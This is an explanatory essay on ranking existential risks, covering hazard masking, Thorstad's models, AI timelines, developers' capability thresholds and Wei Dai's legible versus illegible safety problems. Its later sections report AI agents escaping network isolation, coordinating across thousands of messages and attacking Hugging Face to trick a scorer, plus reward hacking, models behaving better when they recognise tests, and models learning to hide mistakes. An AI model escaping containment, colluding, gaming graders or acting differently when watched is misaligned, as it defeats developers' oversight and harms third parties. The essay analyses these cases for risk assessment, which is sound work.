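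If Ord's total is right, removing any one hazard is worth at most a sixth less because of all the others, so masking would rarely change a ranking. It matters much more to people who expect AI to be fatal, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they regard superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as almost certain doom. If that means a risk of 95%, removing the 5% pandemic risk raises the chance of survival by only a quarter of a percentage point.

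A risk can also rank low without being masked by another. Ord estimated the existential risk from climate change over the next century at one in 1,000, and the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000. Removing the climate risk would therefore add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, even in a world without AI.

### Why high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

These estimates cover a single century, but most of what extinction would destroy lies in later centuries. Many people who think the risk is high also believe that reducing it has astronomical value, because so many future lives depend on it. Thorstad argues that a high risk undermines the case for astronomical value.

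He starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

Reducing existential risk from 20% to 0.1% per century raises the value of the future from four centuries of human life to 999.

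Suppose that existential risk is r in every century and that each century survived is worth v. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, with later risks unchanged, raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for later ones, which comes to v ÷ r. The expected gain is therefore (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv. The size of the risk cancels out because a larger r increases the gain in the chance of survival but lowers the value of surviving in the same proportion. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a risk of 2%.

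Reducing the risk of extinction by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A reduction of x is worth xv ÷ r, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk r is 0.2% as when it is 20%. This is the same product rule, but the background risk now includes every danger in every later century.

The effect on published figures can be huge. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He multiplied the reduction by 10¹⁶, the number of people who would live if Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) objects that humanity could hope to last that long only if the risk in every century were tiny. If the risk were a constant 20% per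 century, the same reduction in this century's risk would be worth about 50 lives.

Thorstad also applies the argument to a single hazard. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. The table shows one of their three estimates and how it changes when Thorstad includes the total existential risk.

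| Assumption | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, biological risk cut this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100. On these figures, a donor who thinks humanity faces a 20% risk every century should prefer malaria nets to biosecurity. But the result depends at least as much on the size of the biological risk. Under another of the three estimates, that risk is at least 100 times as large, and the cost in the third row falls to between $250 and $1,000.

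More generous assumptions about the future raise the value of reducing risk, but they also make that value fall more steeply as the assumed risk rises. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of v if the risk starts at 20%.

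Campaigners who stress how high the risk is may therefore be helping their opponents. Still, v is the value of a century of human life, so a tenth of it is a very large benefit. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the claim that it does astronomically more good than other good causes.

### If the danger is temporary

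Few people who put this century's existential risk at 20% expect it to stay there for ever. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this stage become much safer. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, reducing risk now could give humanity a long and safe future.

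Thorstad models this with a risk of r for N centuries, including the present one, followed by a much lower constant risk. If S is the value of the future once the danger has passed, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which can't exceed v. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. The table shows the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

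| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Reducing risk is extremely valuable if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad explains why the length of this period matters so much by comparing someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should make great efforts to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

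A high present risk can strengthen the case for reducing it. For a given proportional cut, the second part of the formula is largest when r equals 1 ÷ N. If the danger lasts two centuries, the same proportional cut adds about eight times as much to the chance of reaching safety when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%.

Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period could restore the astronomical value, but he argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect the risk to fall so far so soon. He examines three attempts to give one.

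Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Ord lists virtues that humanity as a whole might acquire, including patience and unity. Thorstad thinks the account lacks detail and doubts that such changes would be large enough. For example, the government of a country with 5% of the world's population would have only twenty times as many people to protect if it governed a united world, and he thinks the required change is orders of magnitude larger.

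In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, existential risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies divide their spending in the best way, although each country has a reason to let others pay for global safety.

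The third argument is that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets. Settlements would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are millennia away.

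These objections show that the hypothesis is unproven, but even a modest chance that it is true may make reducing risk very valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.01% per century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16v. It would be worth less than v only if the chance of the safe future were under about 0.6%. Philosophers disagree about how far to rely on small chances of vast gains, but a 10% chance is not very small.

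Thorstad also leaves aside, as too difficult for a single paper, the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period. It could do so, for instance, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks. AI would then be a possible way to reduce the risks it hides, as well as the more pressing hazard.

### Which danger should come first

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which persist while the world stays as it is, from step risks, which arise when it changes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk grows with the time spent in a state. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, does not generally depend on how long the change takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example. Waiting ten years to build superintelligence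 means ten more years of exposure to asteroids and nuclear war, but it need not make the transition more dangerous and might make it safer.

The order in which two dangerous technologies arrive matters if the first can make the second safer. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence could reduce other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Humanity would have to survive the risks from both technologies if nanotechnology came first, but might avoid the danger from nanotechnology if superintelligence came first.

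Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first and a good outcome removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 70%. But people who hurry to build superintelligence first may build it less carefully. If haste raised its risk from 30% to 44%, the chance of survival would fall back to 56%.

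Such help can reverse the usual effect of masking, seen when repairing the rocket engine made the heat shield more important. In the next table, a pandemic has a 5% chance of ending humanity but could strike only after the danger from AI has passed. AI currently has a 50% chance of killing everyone and, if it does not, has no effect on pandemics.

| What happens to the danger from AI | Chance of surviving AI | Pandemic risk afterwards | Points gained by removing the pandemic risk |
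|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50% | 5% | 2.5 |
| A lasting ban prevents superintelligence | 100% | 5% | 5 |
| Safe superintelligence prevents nine in ten such pandemics | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

The ban and safe superintelligence both remove the danger from AI, but the ban doubles the value of work on pandemics, while safe superintelligence cuts it by four-fifths. How much pandemics will matter once AI is no longer a threat therefore depends on how the threat ends. Pandemics that could strike before superintelligence arrives are a separate case, because neither a good nor a bad outcome from AI would prevent them.

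State risks also affect how long to wait before building superintelligence. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to build it is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as that year's background risk. A background risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. If another year of work would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 19.6%, the chance of success would rise from 80% to 80.4%. This proportional gain of 0.5% exceeds the year's background risk, so waiting would be worthwhile. Better pandemic defences would lower the background risk and make it safer to wait longer. Their full value could then exceed the value given by the product rule, because the extra time might also make AI safer.

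*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports the surprising result that a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept more of this risk, because their background risk includes ageing. Someone with 40 years left to live faces an average risk of death of roughly 2.5% a year, over ten times the existential risk in the last example.

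Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and would have about 1,400 if it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

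For an individual, ageing is the pressing hazard and can mask the risk from AI. It does not threaten humanity's survival, since new generations replace the old. Bostrom tolerates such high risks largely because he leaves future generations out of these calculations. In *Superintelligence*, he had judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, this was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection does not rest only on future generations, since he is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65.

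### Short AI timelines and slower problems

Some people infer that slow problems hardly matter if powerful AI is close. Suppose a treatment for ageing would take 30 years to develop, or that the worst effects of climate change are 50 years away. By then, they argue, AI will have killed everyone or made the problem easy to solve.

*EA and AI safety schism* criticises many people who work on other causes for disregarding how soon AI could transform the world, which its author expects within 10 to 20 years. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* compares the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, with slow disasters such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The preprint *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* is more moderate. It notes that AI risks may materialise sooner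 than many effects of climate change, and discusses how climate researchers should respond.

The inference holds only if AI arrives before the work brings benefits and then settles the problem one way or the other. Much work on slow problems brings benefits sooner. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and the benefit of a treatment that helps patients next year does not depend on what AI does in 2040. Flood defences can also prevent losses long before the worst warming arrives.

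Short AGI timelines can make some help more valuable. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggests that if safe superintelligence is near, keeping people alive until it arrives might let them live much longer. Its tentative examples include HIV treatment that is too expensive to fund for a lifetime but worth funding for a year, and cheaper mosquito nets that last only a year. In these cases, short timelines affect which health projects to choose, but they do not make health less important.

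Slow projects also keep part of their value if nobody knows when AI will arrive. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By transformative AI he meant systems that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He thought they were unlikely to arrive within nine months but could not rule it out.

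By Ord's median estimate, a climate project that would produce benefits in 2038 has about a 50% chance of doing so before transformative AI arrives. A health project that would produce benefits within two years might have a 90% chance. If AI would make either project useless by arriving first, the climate project should still take priority if it offers more than 1.8 times the benefit for the same money. If there is also a 25% chance that AI leaves the climate problem largely unchanged, the climate project has a 62.5% chance of being useful and needs only about 1.4 times the benefit. The climate project can be given no weight only by someone nearly certain that AI will arrive before 2038 and make it useless.

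AI may also take time to solve a problem even once it is intelligent enough to do so. Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate with no experience. He thinks it might need another six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Work that reduces harm in the meantime would still be valuable.

Ord rejects the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He thinks governments still give too little weight to the possibility that advanced AI arrives early, but he wants different people to specialise in different timelines so that some work on treaties and institutions that take many years to build. He also favours a moratorium on superintelligence. If governments agreed to one, problems that had seemed unimportant under short timelines could matter again for decades, and anyone who had stopped working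 on them would have to resume late.

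## AI hazards that are dormant because systems fail earlier

An AI system can have a dangerous flaw that does no harm yet because the system fails before it can complete a harmful act. Such an act usually takes several steps, and if a model fails at the second, nobody learns what it would have done at the tenth. People who know of the flaw may therefore rate it as minor until the model becomes more capable.

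The pressing hazard here is ordinary failure. The rocket engineers might have run out of money before they repaired the engine, but AI developers are almost certain to reduce ordinary failures, because customers pay for models that finish long tasks. A flaw that is dormant only because systems fail earlier therefore probably won't stay dormant for long.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and the steps are independent. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Raising reliability per step by about a third therefore makes the model complete the task about 21 times as often.

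Suppose also that each model does something harmful at the end of 5% of the runs in which it completes all ten steps. Because the weaker model completes all ten steps less often, it does the harmful act in only about 0.14% of all its runs, compared with about 3% for the stronger model. A tester who makes 100 runs with each model has a 13% chance of seeing the harmful act with the weaker model and a 95% chance with the stronger one.

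In real tasks, however, an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can often retry a failed step. A second attempt at each step would raise the weaker model's success rate from 3% to 39%. If five agents attempt each step and all can continue from any successful attempt, they complete the ten steps 98% of the time, even though each agent still succeeds at a step only 70% of the time. A dormant flaw can therefore become active without any improvement in the model, because people run more copies of it and the copies share their progress.

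One hard step has the opposite effect. If a model is 95% reliable at nine steps and 10% reliable at the tenth, it completes all ten 6% of the time. Making the nine steps perfect would raise this only to 10%.

For years, OpenAI relied partly on such failures for safety. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for its models' most dangerous capabilities, says the models' "own limitations" had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. OpenAI expected this to change soon and planned to rely on safeguards instead.

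### A trial with laboratory novices

A randomised trial in biology shows how a few hard steps can limit the effect of help with the others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work related to making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

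Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

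The main result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for intermediate steps are more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, all except the last step of assembling DNA. During that task, the AI group ordered its first materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows manual technique better than text does.

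Help with the early steps was therefore less useful than it might have been, because people still got stuck later. If better models or an experienced colleague removed the later obstacles, the same early help would let more people finish. A repeat of the trial should record each step again, because counting only the people who finish could miss most of the change.

The trial used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case and note that newer specialised models make fewer of the relevant errors. But the trial left out some obstacles a real attempt would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

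### A known flaw that seemed minor

Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, is a clearer example of a known defect in the models themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that, about a decade ago, learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Most reward hacks in recent models have also been simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer to a test on a public website.

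At that level, reward hacking is mainly a quality problem. It makes test scores unreliable and reinforces bad behavior in the model, so OpenAI worked on finding and fixing individual hacks. Its 2025 framework has no category for reward hacking. OpenAI placed two related dangers, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, in a lower tier of subjects that needed more research.

But OpenAI had foreseen how these dangers might combine with hacking ability. In the same framework, it warned that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's control of all its other risks. This was still a masked hazard in April 2025 because OpenAI's models were not yet capable enough to cause it.

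### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when some agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents most responsible used an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

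*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company.

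Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, said the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

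The incident partly fits the pattern of a masked hazard. The aim of getting a high score by improper means was familiar, and a less capable agent with the same aim would have failed at the first barrier. Cooperation also mattered, as in the example of the five agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability could not have reached alone, even over long runs.

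However, the tendency to cheat had grown along with ability. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them.

Failure at the assigned tasks also contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, but they rarely gave up. A developer who counted only successes at such tasks would have seen none and might have concluded that the agents posed little danger.

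An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The scale of the attack was still unexpected, and one investigator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has not yet tested that claim.

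### Ranking hazards by capability

Developers' safety frameworks partly address masking because they base safeguards on what a model could do rather than on harm already recorded. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three fields, which the table gives in simplified form.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous | Opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent |
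| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create new threats, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| AI research | Is as useful as a good mid-career assistant for every researcher | Can fully automate the research |
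| When OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards | Before release | During development as well |

OpenAI acknowledges that preventing severe harm may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI also designs its tests so that an early failure does not hide later ability. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. In biology, they test for information relevant to each of five stages of making a weapon, so weakness at one stage need not hide strength at another. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

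Developers have several reasons for using thresholds instead of building every safeguard at once. OpenAI argues that only a few capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that a high threshold directs attention to the worst of them. OpenAI adds in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it first published its framework in December 2023, long before its models reached such levels, so that it could plan its response in advance. Safeguards also sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, so applying them to a model too weak to do serious harm would burden its users for little benefit.

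Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also distinguishes known biological and chemical weapons from novel ones. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. The distinction is useful because novices and experts may get stuck at different steps. A novice who wants to copy a known weapon may lack laboratory skill, while an expert may need help only with the design. The trial by Hong and colleagues involved novices, so it gives little reassurance about experts, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions.

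Capability thresholds are less suited to reward hacking, because the danger also depends on what a model tends to do, which Anthropic assesses separately. In its August report, Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, is low. This may be correct for current models but a poor guide to their successors. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

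### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the previous night after a few days of tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first in any field. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the decision the same day.

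The two ratings were therefore about seven months apart, but only 25 days passed between OpenAI's public warning about Astra and the final rating. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was still rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023.

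OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February, and it delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen them further. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards for requests that a model does not refuse. The company, which had a commercial interest in releasing Astra, judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient for release.

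Unlike the engineers in the earlier model of lead times, a developer can gain time by slowing the progress that would activate the hazard, but only in its own models. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to become capable of similar attacks soon. Its 2025 framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor.

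The July incident is stronger evidence that the thresholds can give too little warning. Astra was not involved, but some GPT-5.6 Sol agents were, and OpenAI had rated that model High. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, but OpenAI had not extended its strongest protections to every internal test. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with its normal ChatGPT software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

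The damage in July was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the framework did not fail at its main purpose. But the incident happened during development, at a level where OpenAI requires the full set of safeguards only before release. That is early enough for a danger from outside users, but too late for a flaw that can do harm while the developer is still testing the model.

### Acting on a forecast

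A developer can get more warning by applying a threshold to the models it expects to build. Anthropic has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles how fast AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

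The two statements are compatible because one describes the present model and the other describes what the company should prepare for. However, forecasts can be late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always noticed major accelerations immediately and might miss them in future.

Waiting for proof of a hazard can use up much of the time available to respond to it. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical ability in AI research is whether the company can develop new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, then by the time the company confirmed the result, it would have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator. A model can also reach the Critical level earlier, by outperforming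 human research scientists.

Developers can start some work before a model reaches any threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It expected that it might later face more sophisticated attackers than it could then simulate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this project in October, almost three months early. The project still took more than seven months, about as long as OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. A developer that started similar work only at the High rating might have finished just as its models reached Critical, or slightly later.

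OpenAI has also begun to tie more safeguards to the stage a model has reached. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward, where reward hacking arises) continues. The company would ideally like a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though it accepts that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. These changes should help with flaws that act early, because the protections begin during research.

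### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

Developers can also estimate a dormant flaw's underlying risk by removing the early obstacles in a safe setting. After the July incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same test and added honeypots, fake targets that a model could attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it was better at hacking.

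This is encouraging because it suggests developers can reduce the tendency to cheat while ability increases, but it is limited evidence about rare behaviour. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a clean result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, at which 20,000 agents could make 600 attempts. One model's result also may not apply to another. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes how another OpenAI research model got past its network isolation on 20 September, less than three weeks after the company published the Astra results. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

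A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this as another limitation of its risk assessment, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside researchers may help to find out. ITPro reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

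## Whether solving visible AI problems exposes less visible ones

Developers can test only for flaws they know to look for. If they delay a model's release because of the flaws they find, the delay also protects people from the flaws they missed. Fixing the known flaws ends that protection because the model can then be released.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, based an argument about priorities on this point in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible, or visible, if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if they find it hard to grasp or it lies in a common blind spot.

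Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while they can see that a serious problem is unsolved. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward. But leaders won't delay deployment because of an obscure problem they don't know about, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve that problem. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems does little to prevent existential catastrophe and may even make it more likely, much as making AI more capable would.

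Dai gives the highest priority to explaining obscure problems, since leaders who understand a problem will wait for a solution before deploying AI. He thinks this is almost as good as solving the problem, and better than trying to solve it while it remains obscure, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. A researcher who explains one problem successfully may then have to move to another, because solving the first would now bring deployment forward.

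The visible problem is partly like a pressing hazard, except that it delays the other harm without destroying anything itself. It is as if the engineers grounded every rocket until they had repaired the engine, which would give them time to work on the heat shield.

How much this matters depends on whether leaders wait to release their AI until they have solved the visible problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs five years to solve that problem alone, or three with outside help. Any release will be disastrous unless someone has also solved an obscure problem, and the chance that someone has done so rises by 10 percentage points a year. A company that refuses to wait releases its AI in year three. If the visible problem is still unsolved then, it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

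| | Company waits for the problems it can see | Company releases in year three regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 50% | 18% |
| Outsiders help to solve the visible problem | 30% | 30% |
| Outsiders make the obscure problem visible | 100% | 18% |

Helping with the visible problem is worse than doing nothing if the company has more than a 37.5% chance of waiting. It is worse than explaining the obscure problem if that chance is above about 15%. The 100% is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that the explanation succeeds and that the company then waits ten years.

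### What Dai considers obscure

Dai left examples out of his post because he expected most readers to dismiss a truly obscure problem. Many readers asked for examples anyway, so he published *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years.

Some of the less visible problems are philosophical, such as what moral claims mean and how an AI should make decisions. Others concern the effect of AI on people. Power over a space colony or a vast virtual world might corrupt whoever receives it, and AI might manipulate people, even unintentionally. Dai also worries that human morality often comes from competition for status, and that the results could be frightening if AI helped people act on that morality.

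One strategic item on the list follows from the product rule. If AI could cause a catastrophe in many separate ways, a short pause that addresses only one or two of them achieves little, while each further year of a long pause may be worth more than the one before.

Dai doubts that anyone could explain all these problems to the people who matter. He has some hope that future AI advisers could, but they would need to be good at philosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces an interview with him about whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its ability in coding and science. He suggests it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. They would then have a reason to be cautious even after solving every problem they knew about.

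### Objections to the argument

Researchers may be unable to solve some obscure problems until they have solved more visible ones, a point Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. For example, developers train current models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and this work might teach researchers what they need to know to control far more capable models. Dai questions how strong this dependence is and how promising the existing approaches to controlling those later models are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

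A commenter on Dai's post added that visible problems are often easier to solve. Just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers may be able to demonstrate its flaws in experiments and test remedies. Those demonstrations would also make the flaws visible, so anyone who followed Dai's advice might leave the subject just as progress became possible. This objection is strong for flaws such as reward hacking, which researchers can study much better in capable agents, but it matters less for moral questions that no experiment will settle.

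Another commenter worried less about lost time than about work on visible problems making obscure ones worse. The commenter's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model may learn to conceal its mistakes if raters reward answers that look right.

Dai acknowledges that his account is simplified, because people can partly understand a problem. Working on a solution may be a good way to explain a problem that leaders only partly understand. Some audiences also understand a problem better than others. Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A reader pointed out that someone could join the company to explain obscure problems to its staff, and Dai agreed and hoped that Carlsmith would do so.

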